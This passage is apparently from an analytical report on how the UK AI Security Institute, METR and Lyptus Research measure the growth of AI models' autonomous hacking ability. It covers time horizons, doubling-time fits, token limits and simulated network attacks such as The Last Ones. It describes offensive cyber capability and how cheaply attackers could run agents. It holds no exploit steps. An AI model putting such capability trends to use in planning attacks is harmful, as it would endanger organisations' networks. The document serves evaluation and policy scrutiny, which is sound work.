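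METR had a milder form of the problem. When it left out the tasks whose details were public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the drop came from removing a handful of long research tasks on which the model had done very well, though METR had no sign that the model had memorised them. When a model can do all but the hardest tasks in a suite, a few tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

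In May, AISI said that without its token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate horizons. In July, it nevertheless estimated a horizon of roughly 14 hours for the best current models, with a limit of 50 million tokens. That is longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May, so the estimate seems to come from extending the curve past the data. A penalty can keep such an estimate finite, but its value then depends partly on the penalty's strength.

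### Whether human time measures difficulty for an AI

All of this assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. AISI accepts that there are exceptions but prefers human times as the more objective measure of difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the example of simple spatial reasoning tasks, which people do quickly but which are hard for models.

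For software tasks, the assumption holds well on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the time humans take on a task accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. The assumption holds less well on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. METR reports that the price of a job, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success.

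Hacking tasks that take people longer do seem to require more work from an AI. For 78 of its capture-the-flag tasks, AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any of 11 models had needed to succeed. That number rose roughly in proportion to human time, as it did for METR's software tasks, though with a lot of variation. But the comparison can include only tasks that some model had solved, and models may not fail more often on tasks that require more work. In fact, GPT-5.5 did better on the six longest tasks than on expert-level tasks in general.

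The link between human time and difficulty can be strong overall but weak over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian let the results determine how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. On METR's tasks, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would fall in that flat range. Nobody has published the same check for AISI's suite. If it had a similar flat range, models would pass through it quickly, and some of the doublings there would represent little improvement.

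The main alternative to using human times is to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' own results, as exam designers do with test-takers' results. Nguyen and Fithian calculated ability scores this way, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. That supports METR's ranking of the models and the relative gaps between them. But an ability score has no natural unit or zero, so a rise from 2 to 4 does not mean that a model's ability has doubled. Without human times, AISI could still have told ministers that models were improving quickly, but it could not have given them a doubling time.

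## Fitting the doubling time: eight months, 4.7 months and four

A time horizon describes a single model, so AISI calculates a growth rate by fitting a curve to the horizons of models from different dates. The result depends heavily on which models AISI includes.

### How the fit works

The AI Security Institute fits an exponential curve to results for "the most capable models at any given time". A new model that does worse than an older one therefore has no effect on the rate. On a logarithmic scale, an exponential curve is a straight line:

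log₂ H(t) = a + bt

H(t) is the horizon, in minutes, of the best model in month t. The number a sets the height of the line and b its slope. Each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to log₂ H, so b is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is 1/b.

If the best model has a horizon of 4 minutes and a new model reaches 16 minutes 9.4 months later, the base-2 logarithm of the horizon rises from 2 to 4, which is two doublings. The slope is 2/9.4, or about 0.21 doublings per month, and the doubling time is the inverse, 4.7 months.

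With more than two models, the points rarely lie exactly on a line. The usual solution is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. AISI does not name its procedure, but least squares illustrates how any such fit depends on which models are included. If five models came out at six-month intervals, with horizons of 4, 6, 16, 24 and 64 minutes, the fitted doubling time would be six months. Leaving out the middle model would not change that, but leaving out the first would shorten it to 5.5 months, and leaving out the last would lengthen it to 6.5. Models at either end of the period affect the slope most, so the result depends heavily on where a tester starts the line and whether the newest model is unusual.

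Fitting only the best models also favours lucky scores, because a model is more likely to set a record and enter the fit if it happens to score above its real ability. This makes the horizons slightly too long, but it changes the growth rate only if the effect is stronger at one end of the period than at the other.

### What each figure means over a year

A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. The last column below starts from 16 minutes, AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

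| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | A 16-minute horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 45 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 94 minutes |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 128 minutes |

Doubling every four months instead of every 4.7 gives a horizon almost twice as long after two years.

### How the two AISI estimates differ

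AISI made its two estimates three months apart, and it changed more than the number of models in between.

| | Eight months | 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the estimate | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Period covered | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | Late 2024 onwards |
| Chance of success | 50% in the published chart; AISI later gave the same rate for 80% | 80% |
| Human times | Experts' estimates | Timings for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest |
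| Token limit | None given in AISI's May post | 2.5 million per task |
| How AISI qualified it | "Estimated upper bound" | 4.1 to 5.0 months if any one model is left out |

The right-hand column shows the human times AISI described in May. AISI did not say whether it already had all the timings in February.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) started the second fit in late 2024 because reasoning models emerged then. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. AISI explained in its December 2025 report that this helps them keep track of context and break complex problems into parts, which is useful in a long hacking task. AISI therefore had a reason for starting the line there, but a tester who chooses a starting point after seeing the data can always choose one that makes the trend look steeper.

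### Whether progress really sped up

In its May post, AISI called the change in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months an acceleration. The drop could also come from how AISI measured it, and AISI's published figures allow a rough check of each possible cause.

The change from 50% to 80% reliability is not the explanation, because in November AISI got eight months at both levels.

New models cannot explain much of it either. At eight months per doubling, the horizon doubled 3.75 times in the 30 months from early 2023 to mid-2025. Keeping the 2023 start and adding the models released over the next eight months, to February 2026, would bring the average doubling time down to 4.7 months only if the horizon had doubled more than four more times in that period, a roughly 20-fold rise. The actual rise was much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of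 16 minutes. In July 2026, after the large jumps of April, AISI put the best models at roughly two hours under the same token limit, 7.5 times as long.

Most of the fall must therefore come from the later start, new measurements of the tasks, or both. A later start alone can greatly shorten the doubling time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

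If growth had been steady, a later start would have given about the same rate, so the acceleration is not just a result of starting later. AISI's two periods overlap for roughly nine months, from late 2024 to mid-2025. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months during the overlap, those months account for about 1.9 of the earlier period's 3.75 doublings. The other 1.8 took about 21 months, or more than 11 months each. If both estimates are right, progress before late 2024 was slower than one doubling every eight months, and the speed-up was larger than the change from eight months to 4.7.

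That calculation assumes a doubling time of eight months, which AISI called an upper bound. If the true average for the first period was seven months, the same arithmetic gives about nine months per doubling before late 2024. The speed-up is smaller, but growth still becomes almost twice as fast.

New human times are harder to rule out as the reason the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7. Over the roughly 15 months from late 2024 to February 2026, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows 3.7-fold, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 9.1-fold. New times could account for the whole difference only if they lengthened the long tasks about two and a half times relative to the short ones. METR compared estimates with timed attempts and found that errors of that size are common for single tasks, but most of AISI's errors on long tasks would have had to be in the same direction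 to produce this result. A changed token limit could also have contributed, because the limit affects the growth rate as well as the scores.

AISI could separate these causes by fitting both periods again with the same tasks, human times and token limit. It has not published such a comparison.

The best outside support for the newer rate comes from software engineering. AISI fitted METR's 80% horizons, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. METR uses different tasks and its own measures of how long they take people, so an error in AISI's timings could not have produced that result. But the fit has the same starting point as AISI's own and includes many of the same models, so it supports a doubling time of four to five months since late 2024 better than it supports any figure for earlier years.

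On this evidence, growth probably sped up, but well before Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses. AISI's faster trend began in late 2024, and in November 2025 AISI was still averaging it with the slower years before it.

### How much depends on one model

AISI fitted the 4.7-month trend to a small number of models, so one unusual result could have distorted it. To check, AISI refitted the trend leaving out one model at a time. The doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. Even the longest is far from eight months, so the faster trend does not depend on any single model.

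The full uncertainty must be wider than 4.1 to 5.0 months, because the check detects only problems specific to one model. If AISI has overestimated how long its six longest tasks take people, the horizons of all the strongest models are too long, and leaving out one of them does not correct the others. Nor does it correct for problems with the token limit or the selection of tasks. AISI has not quantified the full uncertainty.

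AISI published no such range for the eight-month estimate, and said in May that its historical estimates used even fewer models. The older figure is therefore probably the less certain of the two, but the ministers' claim that growth had become twice as fast depends equally on both.

### Where the ministers' four months came from

Kendall and Jarvis attributed a doubling time of four months to AISI, but AISI's figure of 4.7 months rounds to five. AISI's May post did not mention the letter or its four-month figure.

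Other statements from that month do not explain the number either. The trade association techUK, in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), attributed it to AISI's "latest report", but AISI's latest cyber report at the time was the Mythos Preview evaluation, which contains no growth rate. A week after sending the letter, Jarvis (2026) mentioned it and AISI's test of Mythos in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, but left out the doubling figure. Narayan (2026) also left the figure out of *Cybersecurity*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about how well prepared the country was for AI-enabled attacks.

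The simplest possibility is that somebody dropped the decimal from AISI's internal estimate of 4.7 months. This explanation doesn't assume an unpublished calculation, and "4 months, compared to every 8" is easier to remember than the exact figure. That would still be a mistake, and it would raise the implied yearly growth from 5.9 times to eight times.

AISI might also have refitted its line to include Mythos Preview, which it had tested by the time of the letter. One strong new model can shorten the fitted doubling time from 4.7 months to four. For example, if nine models came out two months apart and the first eight were exactly on a 4.7-month trend, the ninth would have this effect if its horizon were about 2.2 times as long as the trend predicted. AISI later wrote that Mythos Preview had substantially exceeded the trend, so a gap of this size is plausible. A refit would also explain why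 the ministers put the figure straight after a sentence about Mythos. But AISI published only a pre-Mythos figure in May.

A third candidate is METR's software data. AISI's fit to those data gives a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and four months with it, so either version rounds to four. The ministers' phrase "frontier model capabilities" would suit a figure that covers more than hacking. But AISI published this calculation in May and did not say whether it had been done by mid-April.

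Somebody may instead have rounded the lower end of AISI's range, 4.1 months. That seems less likely, because AISI presented 4.1 as the result of leaving out a model, not as its assessment.

The public record does not show which of these happened. At either rate, the horizon grows more than fivefold in a year, so the difference matters less for the ministers' general point than for anyone who uses the number in a calculation.

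### How the figure changed as people repeated it

The UK government had applied the eight-month rate only to "some cyber tasks", but ministers later applied the newer rate much more widely. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to the defence think tank RUSI on 28 April, said that "AI model capabilities" were doubling every four months instead of every eight. She did not link the figure to cyber tasks. She extrapolated that by the end of 2027 AI would complete in hours what would take software engineers weeks.

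Whether that prediction holds depends on how reliable the AI has to be. There were 20 months left until the end of 2027, enough for five doublings at four months each, or 32-fold growth. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. That would grow to 384 hours, more than nine working weeks, or to nearly six weeks if each doubling took 4.7 months, so the prediction would hold at either rate by this standard. But the same model's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, which would grow to about one working week at the four-month rate and roughly half a week at the 4.7-month rate. Kendall's "weeks" therefore describes work that the AI would fail about half the time, unless growth speeds up again or the projection starts from a stronger model.

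By June, AISI had published its 4.7-month estimate. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* still used four months, but now said that "some model capabilities" were doubling at that rate. Adding "some" was an improvement, but listeners still could not tell which capabilities she meant.

*UK AI Safety Institute*, a gentic.news article that the site labels as AI-generated, gives a different figure, 4.5 months. It credits a post on X by the researcher Ethan Mollick for the findings. AISI's own post does not contain the figure. The 4.5 could be 4.7 rounded to the nearest half, or the approximate midpoint of 4.1 and 5.0, but it is not a separate estimate. The article also says that AISI did not disclose its test environment, although AISI's post describes it.

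The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* correctly gives the doubling time as 4.7 months but says that AISI had revised its estimates upward twice in a few months. AISI had announced one revision, from eight months to 4.7. It then reported that two models had outperformed the revised trend, but it did not calculate a new rate.

### The models above the trend

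AISI's chart has dashed lines for the eight-month and 4.7-month trends. Early reasoning models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are near the bottom left, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are far above both lines. AISI later described these last two models' results as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

AISI's time horizons rose from 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 to about two hours for the best models of July 2026, growing about 7.5 times in roughly nine months. Over that period, they would have grown 3.8 times with a doubling time of 4.7 months and 2.2 times with one of eight months. Two points are too few to establish a new rate, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend when it came out. The two-hour figure is also uncertain, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite.

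The two versions of Mythos Preview also complicate the fit. AISI noted that later versions of a model can change its view of what the best AI can do. A fit that assigns each model one date and one horizon has to account for such an improvement by either correcting the old point or adding a new one, and with so few models the choice could affect the slope.

AISI declined to call its curve a prediction, and wrote in May that its evidence could not show how the pace would develop or when AI would reach any particular level of ability. Kendall and Jarvis, however, used the figure to tell businesses to expect capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year and to "plan accordingly for that outcome". A business can reasonably plan for an outcome that is only likely, but the expectation that growth would continue came from the ministers, not from AISI's measurement.

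### Whether AISI has a newer estimate

In July 2026, AISI repeated the 4.7-month figure and added that the trend for models from the previous year was steeper when it gave them more tokens. It did not report a doubling time for the steeper trend. As of late October, AISI's blog listed no later post devoted to the growth rate.

Since then, AISI has described the speed of progress without giving a rate. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI said in December that cyber capabilities had advanced faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year. AISI evidently makes forecasts separately from its fitted curve, which it declines to call a forecast. The remark also suggests that AISI internally considered a doubling time of 4.7 months too slow for 2026.

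The December results cannot provide the missing rate, because they come from a cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the range took 15.4 hours, but that is the model's working time, not a time horizon. To measure how fast the newest models are improving on the old scale, AISI would need self-contained tasks that take experts well over 12 hours, and people to time them. The harder tests it announced in May were new and improved cyber ranges with active defences.

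## How the rate depends on the token limit and the choice of tasks

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months applies to agents limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, newer models gained more than older ones, and the trend became steeper. The choice of tasks also affects the rate, and two other groups have measured it on their own tasks.

### Why AISI limits each attempt

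The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives two reasons for the token limit. First, it keeps results comparable across years. If AISI had allowed 2024 models 2.5 million tokens and 2026 models 50 million, part of the improvement would have come from the larger allowance. Second, the limit makes models fail some tasks, which the horizon calculation requires. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at the one long task it had sometimes failed under the limit.

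AISI calls 2.5 million tokens a relatively low limit. Such token counts usually include what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its earlier commands and their results before each new step. If that history averages 50,000 tokens, the agent reaches the limit after 50 steps.

A low token limit had little effect on how well older models performed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that, until late 2025, many models soon stopped benefiting from a larger token budget. They lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly, so extra tokens mostly added expense.

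A fixed limit could even make progress look too fast, because it favors models that use fewer tokens. If two models can solve exactly the same tasks with unlimited tokens, but the newer one needs half as many, the newer one will have a longer horizon under a limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did need fewer tokens for the hacking tasks they could solve. In AISI's results, however, a stronger effect worked in the opposite direction.

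### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from tests that let models do much more work on each task. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the agent's work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that helped agents keep track of a longer history.

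The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those as tasks the agents could not solve. The samples were large enough to show that more tokens help, but too small to give precise success rates.

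An attacker could easily afford these budgets. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing a model is more expensive because it takes many attempts. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550.

Irregular suggests judging a token budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, the cost per success is $25. As the budget grows, this figure falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

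#### Hacking compared with other subjects

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, studied the effect across seven sets of tasks. Their data on self-contained hacking tasks cover ten models, from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to the stronger version of Mythos Preview. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. The test software reported to the agent whether it had succeeded, but not whether it had made partial progress.

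All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though a model counted as improving if it gained as little as one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. Even so, the tests did not reach the limit of what any of these models could do.

Larger token budgets helped more in some subjects than in others. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points, although McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, raising it from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, also rose by 0.3 points, but testers already allow about 16 million tokens on that test, and the study raised the limit to just under twice that.

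This is probably because an agent can check its own work in some subjects but not in others. A hacking agent can run an exploit, see it fail and try another. An agent answering a medical question usually has nothing to test its answer against, so thinking longer may not improve it. The measured growth rate of hacking ability is therefore unusually sensitive to the token limit.

### How the limit changes the doubling time

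In July 2026, AISI calculated 80% horizons at several token limits.

| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model, which AISI does not name | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times |
| The best models of July 2026 | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times |

The low token limit shortens the newest models' horizons most, which makes progress look slower than it is. If it shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. But longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A model with a 16-minute horizon fails most long tasks anyway, so the limit makes little difference to it. A model that could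 manage tasks of several hours will more often run out of tokens before it finishes.

This relationship is loose, since Mythos Preview completed tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens. Even so, AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

AISI did not publish a doubling time for the steeper trend. On a logarithmic scale, a slope 1.6 times as steep divides the doubling time by 1.6. If the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit that year, it would have doubled every 2.9 months at 50 million tokens, growing about 17 times in a year instead of 5.9. The doubling time at the lower limit was probably shorter than 4.7 months, because the year included the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the doubling time at 50 million tokens may have been shorter than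 2.9 months.

The 60% figure is much less certain than the direction of the change, because the 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI described in May. A simplified calculation with only two models shows roughly how much the figure depends on that horizon. If the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend implies that the extra tokens increased the horizon of the best model from a year earlier about 2.4-fold, compared with sevenfold for the newest model. If the newest model's horizon were really 10 hours, its increase would be fivefold and the trend would be about 40% steeper.

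#### Which limit to use

Keeping the token limit fixed helps a tester see whether models have become better at the same work. The higher limit is more relevant to a company assessing what it may face, because an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI reports that the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million tokens than with 50 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that higher token limits also improve results on cyber ranges.

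A third approach would set the limit in dollars instead of tokens. As tokens become cheaper, the same $10 buys a longer attempt, so an attacker's horizon can grow even if the model stays the same. None of AISI's published doubling times includes this effect.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at the same token budgets, across a wide range, so that readers can see the whole curve. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in July that it now tests leading models at several budgets. But it still used the old limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt that month when it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on 70 of its narrow tasks.

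### METR's rate for software tasks

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and machine learning, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also lists cybersecurity tasks.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's own fit for models released after 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, or 4.2 months. This is the same as AISI's fit to METR's 80% horizons, with a 95% range from 3.4 to 5.2 months. METR's fit is probably for the 50% horizon, but METR reports that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

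AISI holds every model to a tight token limit, whereas METR makes six attempts at each task within a token and time limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. The similarity between their doubling times, 4.2 months for METR and 4.7 for AISI, is therefore less impressive than it looks. With a more generous limit, AISI might well have found that hacking ability was growing clearly faster than software ability.

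#### How firm METR's figure is

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people at least eight hours, compared with six in AISI's suite. The extra tasks made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise, lowering the upper end of its range from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The newest models soon also became too capable for this suite to measure reliably. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement is "extremely noisy". METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

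The growth rate is much more stable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in those times as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

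ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those people would have finished sooner than a typical expert, making the hard tasks look shorter, and METR's figure would understate growth. AISI's human times could have the same bias, since AISI may have needed unusually skilled people to finish its longest tasks.

METR revised its measurements again on 20 November 2026. The new work, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires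 judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

### Lyptus Research's rate for hacking tasks

The nearest outside comparison with AISI's suite began as a solo project by Sean Peters, who applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks in June 2025. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a doubling time of roughly five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of the time. The limitations it lists include that each model had only one attempt at each task.

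AISI put the best models' 50% horizon in the same period at more than an hour, at least ten times as long as Peters's estimate. Peters's growth rate is still close to the one AISI later adopted. Differences in tasks, human completion times and test conditions could all contribute to the gap in horizons.

Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that this work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus repeated the study on a larger scale, with seven sets of tasks and models released between 2019 (GPT-2) and early 2026. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, Lyptus built a collection of 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates.

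This larger study produced the doubling times mentioned earlier, 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder reports that with 2 million tokens, the best models of early 2026 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours.

#### Tokens or second chances

Lyptus also raised the token limit to 10 million and reran the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

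Some of this 3.4-fold increase may come from the second chance rather than the extra tokens. A model that solves a task half the time will succeed 75% of the time if it gets a second try whenever it fails, even with the same budget. If a model's odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, as in the earlier invented example, one retry would lengthen its 50% horizon about 2.4 times.

That calculation assumes each attempt is independent, so it exaggerates the effect. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail, so a retry adds little. The extra tokens' true contribution probably lies between the two extremes. This problem should affect AISI's comparison less, because an agent with a larger budget continues the attempt it has begun.

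### How far the measurements agree

| Measurement | Tasks | Reliability | Tokens per attempt | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Self-contained hacking | 80% | 2.5 million | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Self-contained hacking | 80% | 50 million | Models of the previous year | Not published; trend about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | Software, machine learning, some hacking | 80% | METR's own limits | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview |
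| METR's own fit, as reported by Metavert | Software, machine learning, some hacking | Probably 50% | METR's own limits | After 2023 | 4.2 months |
| Peters | Hacking, five sets of tasks | 50% | Not stated | Up to June 2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking, seven sets of tasks | 50% | 2 million for the newest models | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking, seven sets of tasks | 50% | 2 million for the newest models | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

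The recent doubling times range from 4 to 5.7 months, which correspond to growth of 8 and 4.3 times a year. Some of the difference between AISI's and Lyptus's estimates may come from their starting dates. Lyptus's shorter period begins at the start of 2024 or soon after, so it probably includes several months of slower progress before the first reasoning models.

The three studies are only partly independent. Lyptus and AISI both borrowed METR's method, so if human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI, all three could be wrong in the same way. They also tested many of the same models, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their results can confirm one another, but they all measure the same progress, and if it slows next year, none of the three trends will hold.

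The AISI, METR and Lyptus studies differ in their tasks, the people who timed them and their token limits. A mistake in AISI's choice of tasks could hardly have produced similar growth in the other two studies' results. Their agreement makes it very likely that the horizon on self-contained tasks has doubled every four to six months since 2024. It cannot settle whether the doubling time for hacking is 4.7 months or four, because changing the token limit alone can shift the doubling time by more than that difference.

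The horizons themselves also differ. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, whereas Lyptus puts it at 3.2 hours. A company that wants to know the length of attack a given model could carry out would get very different answers.

### Tasks from real work

The tasks behind these rates have clear goals, and computers can mark nearly all of the tasks. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth is much slower on messier work. Naam used internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of research task that agents complete 80% of the time. After an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks, the estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

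Part of that gap comes from how the testers measure human time. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while an employee who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. But even a tenfold difference would leave a threefold or fourfold gap, and Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

OpenAI's figures look better at lower levels of reliability. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had begun to give them easier work.

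In November 2025, AISI found the same doubling time for hacking tasks at 50% and 80% reliability. If real attacks are more like the research work at OpenAI, the two rates could differ, and models would succeed occasionally at long attacks well before they could do so reliably. An attacker who can tolerate many failures would benefit from the faster rate.

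## Testing whole attacks on simulated networks

An intruder in a company's network has to combine many hacking skills, often over many hours, and recover when something goes wrong. The AI Security Institute uses its cyber ranges to test whether models can do this. The institute wrote in July 2026 that an attack on a range starts just after the intruder gains access to the network.

Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long attack. If an agent has a 96% chance of completing each of 32 steps and has to stop at its first failure, it will finish the whole attack only 27% of the time. At 98% per step it will finish 52% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and agents can often try again, but the arithmetic helps explain why a model that does well on single tasks may seldom complete an attack. It also means that a modest gain in reliability can make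 complete attacks far more common.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, has around 20 machines in four separate sections, according to The Decoder. The agent begins without a login and has to reach a protected database. The 32 steps run from surveying the network to taking it over.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models took longer to solve it than to solve The Last Ones. Step counts from different ranges are therefore not comparable.

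AISI counts complete attacks, and on The Last Ones it also records how many steps the agent finished. An agent that finishes most of the steps gets some credit, which it would not in a capture-the-flag task. But finishing 16 of the 32 steps is not necessarily half the work, since some steps may take far longer than others.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) left the ranges out of its doubling estimate because there were only two, each would have added just one long task, and the test conditions were different. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on a range but only 2.5 million on a narrow task.

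The results of the two kinds of test also don't fit on a single scale of task length. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the narrow tasks that take an expert eight to 12 hours. The Last Ones takes an estimated 20 hours, and even the stronger version of the model, with a token limit 40 times as high, failed four out of ten attempts. On the invented curve used earlier, where the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a 60% success rate at 20 hours implies about 71% at 12 hours rather than the observed 100%.

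Success may fall off more steeply than that beyond 12 hours. More likely, a chain of linked steps is harder for a model than a single problem that takes a person just as long. If so, time horizons from the narrow suite overstate how long an attack a model can complete.

### What a larger token budget adds

In March 2026, AISI published results for seven models on the two ranges. Its paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports that raising the token limit tenfold, from 10 million to 100 million, improved performance by up to 59%, enough to take an agent from 10 steps to about 16.

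In its April chart for The Last Ones, AISI includes four models, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, that had only five attempts each at 100 million tokens, compared with 10 or 15 at the lower limit. AISI ran the two oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only up to 10 million tokens, so the chart doesn't show whether more tokens would have helped them. AISI's experience with narrow tasks suggests that they would have made little difference. The newer models were still making progress at 100 million.

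### The first complete attacks

In April, the early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it finished in total, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

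Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI pointed out that it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the result does not show that the model is bad at attacking industrial ones. GPT-5.5 also got stuck in the IT systems later that month.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, but AISI has published two different scores for it. The Decoder's report on the evaluation of 30 April gives two complete attacks in ten attempts, while AISI's post of 13 May gives three and does not explain the change. With ten attempts, one more success raises the success rate by ten percentage points.

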